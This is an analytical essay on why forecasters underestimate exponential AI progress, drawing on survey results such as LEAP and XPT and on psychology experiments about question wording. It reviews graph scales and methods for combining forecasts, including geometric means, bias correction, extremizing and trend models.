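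Thinking in doublings does not always raise a forecast. Mayland expected driverless cars to provide 2.2% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030, about three further doublings in three years. LEAP's median expert expected 7.3% in 2027, more than three times Mayland's figure.

Even people who think in multiples can misjudge them. Cotra predicted in January that the three companies' annualised revenue would reach $110 billion in December 2026, up from $30.5 billion, and called this roughly a fivefold increase. The predicted increase is 3.6-fold, and a fivefold increase would bring revenue to $153 billion.

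The LiveCodeBench forecast is a more likely example of linear thinking. The leading models had each solved one problem in 15, or 6.7%. The median expert expected a gain of about 7 percentage points in 2026 and then about 5 a year until 2030. Scores that start this low usually rise at an increasing rate. But a panelist who doubted that current methods could solve the hard problems could give the same forecast, and only the panelist's expected rate of progress would distinguish that doubt from linear thinking.

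Outdated baselines clearly caused some of the errors. They account for about half of the revenue error, and the 2022 researchers placed milestones in the future that AI had already reached. Old information does not always make a forecast too low, though. *AI 2027* used a starting level for AI research speed-ups in early 2025 that its authors later decided was too high, which is the main reason they rate those speed-ups as behind schedule.

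Caution may explain why superforecasters gave lower probabilities than experts on every AI outcome in the table above. They earned their reputation largely on geopolitical questions, where dramatic changes are rare. Predicting no change works well on many subjects. On the 38 XPT questions with known answers, the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters could not beat a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. Many of those questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, so predicting no change works well across the set, but it will fail on the few questions where change is fast.

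However, the same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Plants that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. People who were generally reluctant to predict steep growth would not have made such high forecasts for carbon removal.

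The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology, and overall the two groups were almost equally accurate. The experts' optimism would make sense if people who believe in a technology are more likely to work on it. If so, the experts did better on AI partly because they were hopeful about a field that then did well.

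The 2025 survey gives this idea less support. Its respondents expected unusually fast AI progress and predicted benchmark scores well, and the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's staff finished in the top tenth. But among respondents, those who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner. The difference was small enough to be chance, so beliefs about human-level AI were of little use in identifying who would predict the next year's scores well.

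The choice of questions may matter as much as anything the forecasters did. People write new benchmarks for tasks that AI cannot yet do but might soon, and developers then work to raise the scores. When forecasters see a low score on a new test, they have little past data, and scores are often about to rise steeply. This was the case for MATH in 2021 and FrontierMath in late 2024. Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, where the score was already 72%.

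Organisers also prefer questions with answers that anyone can check, and AI improves fastest on such tasks because developers can train it with automatic grading. Cotra acknowledges that she chose her ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models did badly on METR's new open-ended tasks. The same forecasters could have proved too optimistic in a tournament with more questions about weddings and research judgement and fewer about mathematics.

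## Ways of asking that reduce the error

Many of the low forecasts came from compounding at too low a rate or starting from an old figure, and rewording the question might prevent some of these mistakes. Psychologists have tested several wordings, mostly on students and members of the public. Surveys of AI researchers have also compared a few formats.

### Dates and doubling times

The Swiss students who predicted the size of an epidemic in March 2020 were part of a larger experiment. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, divided 459 students into four groups. Two groups read daily growth rates, and two read the equivalent doubling times. In each pair, one group estimated the number of cases after 30 days and the other how long it would take to reach a million. Every group considered a fast outbreak and a slow one, both starting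 from 974 cases.

The correct answers are about a million cases and 30 days for the fast outbreak, and about 13,000 cases and 80 days for the slow one. The table shows how many students expected too little growth and the median answers.

| What the students read | Estimate of cases was too low | Median cases | Estimate of time was too long | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 26% a day | 90% | 15,000 | 42% | 30 days |
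| Doubling every 3 days | 67% | 256,000 | 21% | 30 days |
| Growth of 9% a day | 65% | 5,000 | 54% | 90 days |
| Doubling every 8 days | 41% | 15,000 | 28% | 80 days |

Giving growth as a doubling time helped by more than 20 percentage points in all four comparisons. It makes the problem easy enough to solve without a calculator. If cases double every three days, ten doublings take 30 days and multiply the cases by about 1,000. A student who reads "26% a day" has to work out the doubling time first.

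Asking for a time also helped, because students' answers then implied faster growth. A student who expects 15,000 cases after 30 days implicitly assumes growth of about 9.5% a day, and at that rate it would take 76 days to reach a million cases. But the median answer from students asked for a time was 30 days. One likely reason is that their question mentioned a million cases, while students who estimated cases had to think of such a large number themselves.

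However, the result for the fast outbreak may overstate the benefit of asking for a time, because someone who guessed "about a month" without working anything out would have been right. The slow outbreak is a better test, since few people would guess 80 days by chance. There, the benefit was only 11 to 13 points, compared with 46 to 48 for the fast outbreak.

Schonger and Sele also asked what the country would gain by slowing the outbreak from the fast rate to the slow one. The correct answer is about 985,000 fewer cases after 30 days, or 50 more days before the total reaches a million. Students who read growth rates and estimated the cases avoided gave a median of 8,600. Those who read doubling times and estimated the delay gave a median of 50 days. Questions about a slowdown in compute have the same structure, so forecasters may find it easier to judge how many months it would delay a milestone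 than how much it would lower the time horizon in a given year.

AI surveys have long asked for dates, and the answers still differ by decades. The students knew the starting number, the growth rate and the target, but a researcher who predicts when machines will outperform people at every task knows none of these. Asking for dates is more promising for measured quantities. For example, a survey could state that training compute doubles every 5.2 months and ask when it will reach 1,000 times today's level. If the trend continues, that will take about ten doublings, or a little over four years.

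### Turning growth into decline

Another approach is to describe growth as a decline in something else. Population growth reduces the number of square miles per person, and inflation reduces the amount of petrol that a dollar buys. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students at Utrecht 21 declining series for the years 1971 to 1975, with 30 seconds for each. Some students predicted the value in 1980, while others predicted the year in which the series would reach a certain level. The correct year was always 1980.

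The pollution index from the earlier experiments, when reversed, is 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, and the correct value five years later is 3. For falling series that started at about this size, the median student took account of 65% of the growth rate (β = 0.65), compared with about 20% for rising series. Based on the fitted values, that student would predict about 10, which is three to four times too high. The same calculation for the rising index gave a prediction 55 times too low. The best quarter of the students were about right. Students who predicted a date did better still, and even the weaker ones were at most about two years late.

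The 20% figure is not reliable because it comes from different students in the 1975 experiment. But Timmers and Wagenaar also compared rising and falling curves directly, by showing 27 students graphs with one of each and asking which would reach the edge first. The two curves always reached it at the same point, but the students chose the falling curve 67% of the time. The preference was strongest for the steepest curves and disappeared for the flattest.

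Falling series are probably easier because most of the change has already happened. When the index has fallen to 403, it has completed 98% of its fall to 3, while a rising index that has reached 148 still has nearly all of its growth ahead. But using a falling series risks overcorrecting, because linear thinking then makes progress look too fast. A straight line through the last two values, 1,097 and 403, falls below zero the next year.

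Some inputs to AI can naturally be expressed as quantities that fall over time. Forecasters can predict the price of a fixed amount of compute instead of the amount of compute a dollar buys. They can also predict the compute needed to match a fixed level of performance. It is harder to find an equally natural inverse for the time horizon.

### Logarithmic axes

People extend straight lines well, and exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Ciccione and colleagues found that using a logarithmic axis reduced people's underestimation of exponential growth. Showing a smooth curve instead of scattered data points also helped.

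*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* describes a similar test during the pandemic. After an explanation of logarithmic scales, 122 volunteers saw the first 20 days of a made-up outbreak and estimated the number of cases on day 30. With a logarithmic axis, their estimates were about right for the slowest outbreak, which grew by an average of 31% a day, but too low for faster ones. With a linear axis, the estimates were too low for every outbreak. For the faster outbreaks, they were lowest when the linear axis ran up to 10,000 cases instead of 1,000, which flattened the part of the curve that people could see. A linear chart of METR's time horizons has the same problem, because any axis long enough to show 12 hours makes GPT-2's two seconds look like zero.

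Other pandemic studies found that many people cannot read logarithmic graphs. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed about 2,000 US residents a graph of Covid-19 deaths and asked in which of two weeks the total had risen more. With a linear axis, 84% answered correctly, but with a logarithmic axis only 41% did, which is worse than guessing.

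The participants also predicted the total number of deaths a week later. On the day of the survey it was 39,014. In a shorter account, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), Romano and colleagues report that people with the linear graph predicted 63,429 on average and those with the logarithmic graph 71,250. The actual number was 54,256. Both groups overestimated the growth, so they did not show exponential growth bias, and a method that raises forecasts could only make theirs worse. A reader objected that logarithmic graphs might lead to better forecasts four weeks ahead, and the researchers agreed that they could not rule this out.

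Ryan and Evers (2021), in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, also report less accurate predictions, but their evidence is weaker. They asked 266 online workers to predict coronavirus cases in four countries up to ten days ahead, and 403 others to do the same for an imaginary country. Their planned analysis found no significant difference between the two kinds of graph in either study. They found one only after switching to a method they considered better suited to extreme answers.

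Much of the conflict arises because reading a value off a graph is a different task from predicting where a curve will go. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues, 2023) tested both tasks on 95 students in Vilnius, half studying computer science and half foreign languages. The students saw a graph of three countries' outbreaks with either a linear or a logarithmic axis.

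| Task | Correct with linear axis | Correct with logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Read the number of cases on one day | 86% | 42% |
| Say when cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Predict which country's path a third would follow | 60% | 96% |

When the students predicted a number, they underestimated growth on the linear graph and overestimated it on the logarithmic one. A logarithmic axis therefore seems to help people see where a trend is heading, but not judge its exact level.

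Many students read a point halfway between 100 and 1,000 on the logarithmic axis as 500, when it means about 300. The computer science students did this more often than the language students (62% against 31%), although that difference could be due to chance. Readers could make a similar mistake with charts of AI time horizons. The point halfway between the lines for 1 hour and 10 hours is 3.2 hours, and someone who reads it as 5.5 starts almost six months too far along a trend that doubles every seven months. Printing the value next to each point would prevent this.

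Computer science students improved much more than language students after seeing two slides of explanation. The share who read the number of cases correctly rose from 35% to 89% among the computer science students, but only from 50% to 58% among the language students. On the linear graph, where the correct prediction was 640, the computer science students' average prediction rose from 414 to 615 and the language students' from 282 to 406. However, both groups were answering the same questions a second time, on graphs with more labels. There was no group that skipped the slides, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the explanation.

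### LEAP's time-horizon forecasts

In a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, LEAP's panelists predicted both how long the time horizon would be on a given date and when it would reach a given length (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The questions used METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. The longest such horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

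The table compares each group's median date for reaching 8 hours with two extensions of that group's forecast for the end of 2026. One extension keeps the doubling time constant from April, and the other adds the same number of hours each year.

| Group | Median forecast for end of 2026 | Implied doubling time | 8 hours at that doubling time | 8 hours in a straight line | Median date given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
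| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | September 2027 | September 2028 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | September 2027 | July 2028 | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | December 2027 | April 2029 | 2037 |

For the experts, going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in 8.4 months is 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours is another 1.2 doublings, so at the same pace the horizon would reach 8 hours in autumn 2027. Even reaching 8 hours at the start of 2030 would mean doubling only every 29 months after December, about four times more slowly.

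Linear thinking would explain the superforecasters' date of 2028, but not the experts' date, because a straight-line projection also gives an earlier date than theirs. The public's date is eight years later than a straight line gives, which resembles the forecasts of laboratory participants who expected the pollution index to rise by less each year than it just had.

The median forecast for December and the median date may come from different people, so they don't show that the typical expert contradicted themselves. Suppose one expert expects 2 hours by December, a second expects 3.4 and a third expects 5. The first and third each assume a constant doubling time and predict 8 hours in 2030 and 2027, respectively. The second expects compute to grow more slowly and predicts 2033. Each expert is consistent, but the medians are 3.4 hours and 2030, a pair of answers that none of them gave.

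The medians show that many experts did not simply extend their own pace. If all of them had, a higher forecast for December would always have meant an earlier date. The same person would then have been the median forecaster on both questions, and the median date would have been September 2027.

Some experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as limits on spending. Others may have doubted that METR could measure such a long horizon. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 80% horizons are about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. A model that reaches 8 hours at 80% reliability would therefore reach about 40 hours at 50%, and measurements with METR's tasks at the time became unreliable at 16 hours.

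Organisers could distinguish doubt from error by showing each panelist the doubling times their two answers imply. A panelist who sees that they predicted a doubling every seven months until December and every 29 months afterwards can explain the change or correct it. Organisers would also learn how many panelists had been inconsistent, which they can't tell from the medians.

The forecasts for December soon looked low. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The increase from the earlier figure of 1.5 hours was, in doublings, nearly nine-tenths of the growth the median expert expected by the end of the year. METR warns that its measurements can come some time after a model's release, so the earlier figure may have understated what AI could do even on the day the survey opened. At the experts'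 doubling time, the horizon reaches 8 hours in February 2027 if the projection starts from the new figure, seven months earlier than if it starts from 1.5 hours.

Their doubling time may also have been out of date, because it matched METR's original estimate. In January, METR (2026) noted that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since it published that estimate, which is a doubling every three and a half months.

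### Baselines, trends and separate inputs

Giving forecasters an up-to-date starting figure should help when they multiply from it, as they did from the old revenue figure in AI Digest's survey. Organisers can also tell panelists when the figure changes and let them revise their answers. But no experiment seems to have compared people forecasting AI from a current baseline with others given an old one, so the evidence for this practice comes from after-the-fact explanations of mistakes.

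A question can also include the trend along with the baseline. *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, a question on the betting site Manifold, gave GPT-5's horizon as a baseline and listed the doubling time that each range of answers implied, so traders saw how fast AI would have to improve when they chose a range. A horizon of 8 hours corresponded to a doubling every seven months, and 12 hours to one every 5.3 months.

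This did not guarantee a good forecast. At one point traders gave a 62% chance that the length would be under 12 hours, roughly what Claude Opus 4.6 reached in February 2026. If organisers supply a wrong trend, it can also mislead forecasters, as the slow AlexNet trend probably did in the XPT. Giving both the long-run and recent doubling times would be safer. A doubling time may also work better than a long list of past values, since Wagenaar and Timmers found that more data points led to lower estimates.

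Asking about inputs separately makes it easier to correct a forecast. The superforecasters' spending forecast was still inaccurate, but others could see which assumption was wrong, replace it and recalculate the date. Such questions work best when they are about growth rates. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues instead asked AI researchers to imagine that the past decade had brought only half as much of a particular input, such as funding, training data or cheaper computing, and to estimate how much less progress AI would have made. So many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspected some had misunderstood this more complicated question.

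"Half" of a change is ambiguous when a quantity grows or shrinks exponentially. If the price of computing fell 20-fold, half of that could be a tenfold fall, or a 4.5-fold fall on a logarithmic scale. Asking what share of the way to human-level AI has been covered is ambiguous in the same way. A survey can avoid the problem by naming a measure, giving its present value and a target, and asking when it will reach the target. Where no such measure exists, as in many of the subfields on Hanson's list, the survey could ask about a fixed list of tasks instead.

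### Answer formats in AI surveys

It is uncertain whether any of these changes would improve AI experts' forecasts. The experiments on doubling times and declining series used only students, and those on logarithmic axes used students, volunteers and members of the public. The computer science students in Vilnius were the participants most like AI researchers, and they did no better than the linguists before the explanation. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues also cite a study in which professional ecologists understood linear graphs better than logarithmic ones, so scientific training may not be enough.

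The format of a question changes AI researchers' answers. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues randomly divided respondents into two groups. The first estimated the probability that machines would outperform people at every task within fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The second estimated how many years it would take for that probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The 50% point was 34 years away in the first group's answers and 17 years away in the second's.

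This 17-year gap is larger than the change between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared and the overall forecast moved 13 years closer. Someone comparing two surveys with different formats could easily mistake the effect of the wording for a change of opinion. The gap may arise because a list of 10, 20 and 50 years makes a date several decades away seem normal.

The gap between "tasks" and "occupations", which had also appeared in 2016, was larger still. The 2023 forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. Since people do their jobs by performing tasks, the second date should not be much later than the first. But the questions also differed in other ways. Before answering, respondents who were asked about occupations considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher,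 and named one that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. These differences may partly explain the 69-year gap.

The effect can be enormous for very small probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a 2025 forum post, cites a survey that the institute published in 2023. When people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The examples may have mattered as much as the form of the answer. The comparison doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth, but someone who has never thought about the question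 may use 5% to mean "very unlikely".

The post mainly criticizes a LEAP question with three scenarios for 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. The critic argued that the lack of an option for less progress might bias answers upwards. One of the report's authors replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so the slow scenario could also cover slower progress. He added that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

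The critic also objected that the institute reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as a probability, when panelists had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. A panelist who was certain that progress would not be rapid would still answer 23% if they expected 23% of the panel to choose that scenario. The institute corrected the wording in December 2025 and is testing the effects of different formats within LEAP.

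Grace and colleagues say they do not know whether asking about fixed years or fixed probabilities gives more accurate forecasts. Their surveys could help settle this, because they asked about every milestone in both formats and AI has since reached many of those milestones. A fair test would also need to include overdue milestones, such as beating the best Angry Birds players. Otherwise, the format that produces earlier dates would look more accurate just because AI reached the other milestones ahead of schedule.

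## Ways of combining forecasts that reduce the error

Averaging many people's forecasts usually reduces the error, because some people's errors cancel others'. In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton collected nearly 800 guesses of the weight of a slaughtered ox at a livestock fair, and the median guess was within 1% of the truth. According to *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, standard explanations of this "wisdom of crowds" assume that different people's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, and that people are right on average.

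Exponential growth bias gives people's forecasts a shared error, which averaging does not remove. Suppose each person's error is the sum of a shared part b and a personal part that varies independently from person to person with standard deviation s. Averaging n answers shrinks the personal part to s/√n but leaves b unchanged. The typical error of the average is then √(b² + s²/n), which cannot fall below the size of b however many people answer.

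### Five forecasters and eight doublings

In this example, a quantity will double eight times, from 1 to 256, and five forecasters each account for only part of that growth. One accounts for 50% of the exponent, so they expect four doublings and forecast 2⁴, or 16. The table compares this group with five forecasters who are right on average.

| Share of the exponent registered | Answers | Median | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
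|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 40, 50, 60 and 90% | 5, 9, 16, 28, 147 | 16 | 20 | 41 |
| 70, 85, 100, 115 and 130% | 49, 111, 256, 588, 1,351 | 256 | 256 | 471 |

The geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, converted back into an ordinary number. In the biased group it is less accurate than the arithmetic mean, but only because the crowd is too low and the single answer of 147 pulls the arithmetic mean upwards. The arithmetic mean is about twice the geometric mean in both groups, so it overestimates when the crowd is right.

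Even 41 is 2.6 doublings below the true value, and a larger crowd would not help much. The biased group has a shared error of about 3.7 doublings and a personal spread of about 1.8. The formula gives a typical error of 3.8 doublings for the average of five such people's forecasts and 3.7 for five hundred.

If the quantity doubles every year and the organisers ask how many years it will take to reach 256, the same five people answer 27, 20, 16, 13 and 9. The correct answer is 8. The median and geometric mean are both about 16, and the arithmetic mean is 17. The choice of average matters little when people are asked for a date, but averaging does not remove the error they share, which is that they all expect growth to take too long.

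For large quantities, averaging logarithms is still the better default. *The ambiguous role of social influence on the wisdom of crowds* (2020) recommends the geometric mean because people's estimates are roughly log-normal, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Crowd control*, prefer the median because they find the logarithms have a sharper peak and more extreme values than a bell curve.

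For probabilities, the equivalent method is to average the logarithms of the odds. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 50%, the ordinary average is 25.5%, but averaging their log odds gives 9%. This method gives more weight to forecasters who are nearly certain, which is unhelpful if they are all too sceptical about the same thing.

### Crowds against simple rules

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, taking the median of participants' forecasts in the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move a typical forecaster into roughly the top sixth. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, so combining forecasts mattered far more than choosing which group to ask.

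The medians showed only weak signs of beating a rule that predicted no change, and they did not beat a rule that extended the current trend. But the questions suited both rules, because many were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. After two years, a forecast of no change is only about 4% too low for a quantity that grows by 2% a year, but it is too low by a factor of 25 for one that grows fivefold a year. Even an excellent forecaster can improve little on the rule in the first case. An average over many questions mostly reflects whichever kind is more common.

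AI Digest's survey about 2025 had more questions on fast-moving quantities, and the crowd did much better on that survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that the median forecast was more accurate than a no-change forecast on all five AI tests and on AI companies' revenue. The no-change forecast was more accurate only on the share of Americans who name technology as the country's main problem, which barely moved.

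Extending the trend is a stronger baseline for judging the crowd's forecasts, but people can disagree about what the trend is on AI questions. The LEAP experts' median forecast for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which matched METR's original doubling time. The faster pace that METR had measured more recently would have given 7.9 hours. The result of comparing the crowd with the trend would depend on which pace the organisers chose.

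A median can also hide a mistake that everyone made. The $35 million forecast for the largest training run of 2024 was the median of more than 30 superforecasters' answers. Discussion can make this worse. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* explains that people who hear others' estimates usually move towards the most common values, so a biased group ends up agreeing more closely on a wrong answer. XPT participants debated in teams, so their errors were probably not independent.

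The AI Digest survey provides a rough test for shared errors. About a third of respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. If their errors were independent and their ranges well judged, about 80% of the ranges should have contained the result on every question. Epoch AI found that 87% did for SWE-bench Verified but only 58% did for revenue, where too many people were wrong in the same direction.

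The survey's most accurate median, for FrontierMath, was partly luck. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterward. Combining the two groups gave a median of 40%, almost exactly the actual score of 40.7%. A different mix of early and late answers would have made the median less accurate.

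### Correcting a crowd by its measured bias

If a crowd makes the same error every time, organisers can measure that error on old questions and remove it from new forecasts. Kao and colleagues proposed corrections of this kind in 2018. Jayles and colleagues measured the bias on 98 questions from an earlier study that asked people to estimate large numbers, either from general knowledge or by looking at a large group of objects. The logarithm of the median estimate was about 0.9 times the logarithm of the true value. At that ratio, the median estimate would be about 250,000 when the true value is a million, and about 126 million when it is a billion. Organisers can correct this bias by dividing the logarithm of the median estimate by 0.9.

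The ratio was stable in a new experiment with 216 students, at 0.88 on 18 of the old questions and 0.91 on 18 new ones. Students in groups of 12 answered each question, saw between one and eleven of the others' answers, and then answered again. They saw either answers chosen at random, those closest to the group's median, or those closest to the corrected median. The group's second answers improved most when students saw the answers closest to the corrected median. The corrected median was therefore useful for choosing which answers to show people, but Jayles and colleagues did not test it as a replacement for the group's answer.

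This correction would not work for AI forecasts, because its result depends on the units. It turns a median of 250,000 people into about a million, but if the same answer is expressed as 250 in units of a thousand people, it becomes about 460 thousand. A median forecast of 10²⁷ FLOP would become 10³⁰. Forecasters of a growing quantity need to correct the predicted growth from a known starting value.

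The median of the five biased forecasts above is 16, or four doublings, which is half the true number. Doubling the exponent therefore gives exactly 256, but the organisers would have to know that the forecasters had captured half of the doublings. The Swiss students who estimated the size of an epidemic captured about 40% of the growth rate when it was fast and 60% when it was slow. Correcting the median of 16 for a 40% share gives 1,024, while correcting it for a 60% share gives 102.

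Forecasts of AI have varied even more. The table applies the same measure to the medians in AI Digest's survey. For tests, it uses the odds of success. A share below 100% means the forecast growth was too low. For revenue, the forecast growth is the forecast divided by the outdated figure that respondents saw, so the share leaves out the error in that figure.

| Quantity | Forecast growth | Actual growth | Share of the exponent registered |
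|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 3.0× | 8.5× | 52% |
| OSWorld | 4.6× | 8.2× | 73% |
| AI companies' revenue (forecast growth from the survey's outdated baseline, actual growth from the corrected one) | 3.4× | 4.8× | 79% |
| FrontierMath | 2.1× | 2.2× | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.9× | 1.7× | 207% |
| Americans who name technology as the top problem | 4.4× | 1.4× | 454% |

The geometric mean of the shares is 90%, excluding the last row, which is about public opinion. But with only five results, the 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 171%, so it is unclear whether a correction should raise or lower the next forecast. Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the results as independent when the same people made all the forecasts, all about a single year.

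A correction based on one earlier result could have made a later forecast much worse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Jacob Steinhardt as saying that the MATH result in his forecasting contest fell in "the far right tail" of the predictions. On the measure used in the table, the 2021 forecast for MATH predicted only 26% of the growth. Correcting the FrontierMath forecast by that figure would have raised it from 40% to 85%, but the actual score was 40.7%.

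By mid-2025, only 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers, and the next group will not have answers until 2030. Organisers can get data faster by asking forecasters about the next few months, but a bias measured over months might not carry over to forecasts for 2040.

### Extremizing

Another common adjustment, called extremizing, moves a combined probability further from 50%. An average ignores how much separate evidence people have, and extremizing corrects for this.

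*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example in which the average of two forecasts is too low. A coin has an unknown bias, and every chance of heads from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the outset. Two experts each see a different flip, and both see heads. Each should now put the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3, so the average is also 2/3, but someone who had seen both flips would put it at 3/4. Multiplying the log odds of the average by 1.58 corrects it, raising the odds from 2 to 1 to 3 to 1. If both experts had seen the same flip, 2/3 would already be right.

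Satopää and Ungar prove a general version of this result in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015). If forecasters differ but each is reliable, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, any weighted average of their forecasts is underconfident. They also tested a version of extremizing for quantities, using statistical models instead of people to make forecasts about 1,030 samples of concrete. Extremizing cut the squared error of the average of two models' forecasts by 14% when the models used entirely different information about each sample, but by only 4% when they shared some information.

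The proof assumes that forecasters are unbiased, and exponential growth bias is a reason to doubt this. If forecasters share a bias, extremizing usually makes it worse. The superforecasters in the XPT gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Multiplying their log odds by 1.58, as in the coin example, reduces this to 0.26%. AI did win gold by then, so extremizing would have made their forecast less accurate.

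Moving the average forecast away from 50% may also adjust it in the wrong direction, because the correct reference point is how often the event happens in general. Satopää and Ungar give the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have found evidence of rain, so the adjustment should raise the figure, even though that brings it closer to 50%.

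Most AI questions have no agreed reference point for adjusting forecasts. For example, LEAP's median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. Moving this forecast away from 50% lowers it. But the historical rate of one solution in 25 years implies a chance of about 19%, and moving the forecast away from that figure raises it slightly.

The choice of reference point matters even more for growing quantities. The geometric mean of the five biased forecasters' answers is 20, or 4.3 doublings. Multiplying its distance from no change by 1.58 gives 6.8 doublings, which raises the answer to 115, much closer to 256. But if the reference point is the existing trend of eight doublings, the same adjustment lowers the answer to 4.5. Satopää and Ungar acknowledge that both the amount and the direction of the adjustment have to come from earlier questions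 with known answers, and such data are scarce.

### Weighting people by their record

Organisers can also give more weight to people who have been accurate before. A tournament that the US intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015 showed that this can work well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that tracking accuracy identified people and methods that did substantially better than simple baselines, but it calls extending such weights to long-range questions an open problem.

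A good record in one subject may not be enough to predict accuracy in another. In the XPT, superforecasters had the best records but did worse than the domain experts on the four AI outcomes. An organiser who relied on past accuracy alone would have chosen the worse forecast on AI, but the better one on climate technology, where experts were even more overoptimistic than superforecasters. Giving the two groups' average probabilities for the AI outcomes equal weight produces about 17%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters alone.

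Weighting forecasters by their track records might also make little difference to long-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of several risks by 2100. If accurate and inaccurate forecasters hold the same range of views, giving the accurate ones more weight hardly changes the combined forecast.

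Weights based on accuracy on AI questions would be more relevant. LEAP's panelists disagree enough for the weights to matter, and the Forecasting Research Institute has said it looks forward to learning which panelists were most accurate and what they believe about other topics. But a panelist who gave high forecasts for several tests before one large jump in AI ability would look skilled on all of them. Organisers would need results from periods of both fast and slow progress to distinguish good judgement from constant optimism.

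### Combining experts with trend models

Forecasters can also combine a crowd's forecasts with those of a statistical model that handles compounding correctly. The best evidence comparing the two comes from energy technology. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked past forecasts of six technologies' costs, some from expert surveys and others from four models that extended past data, against the actual costs in 2019.

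The models' median forecasts were closer to the actual cost than the experts' for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a research centre involved in the work. The models' 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges also contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. For 2030, the experts again mostly gave narrower ranges than the models, which suggests that the experts were still too confident.

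But both methods predicted costs that were too high for five of the six technologies. Averaging the expert and model forecasts could not have corrected this, because the average of two figures that are too high is also too high. Meng and colleagues think that government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector, so that progress outpaced both the historical trends and the experts' expectations.

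Large panels of experts can also underestimate how fast costs will fall. In 2015, Wiser, Jenni and colleagues surveyed 163 leading wind experts for *Expert Elicitation Survey on Future Wind Energy Costs*. The experts expected costs to fall by 24–30% by 2030. Beiter, Wiser and colleagues report in *Expert Elicitation Survey Predicts 37% to 49% Declines in Wind Energy Costs* that costs fell far faster than the 2015 survey had predicted. Experts surveyed in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be half what the earlier panel had forecast.

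The energy study covers only six technologies, and its forecasts extend at most ten years ahead. The technologies belong to one sector and benefited from some of the same policies, so they are not six independent tests. Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models are better in all or even most cases.

A wider test supports the use of trend models, though it did not include experts. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared how well six formulas predicted the past costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, was the most accurate. A generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was nearly as accurate.

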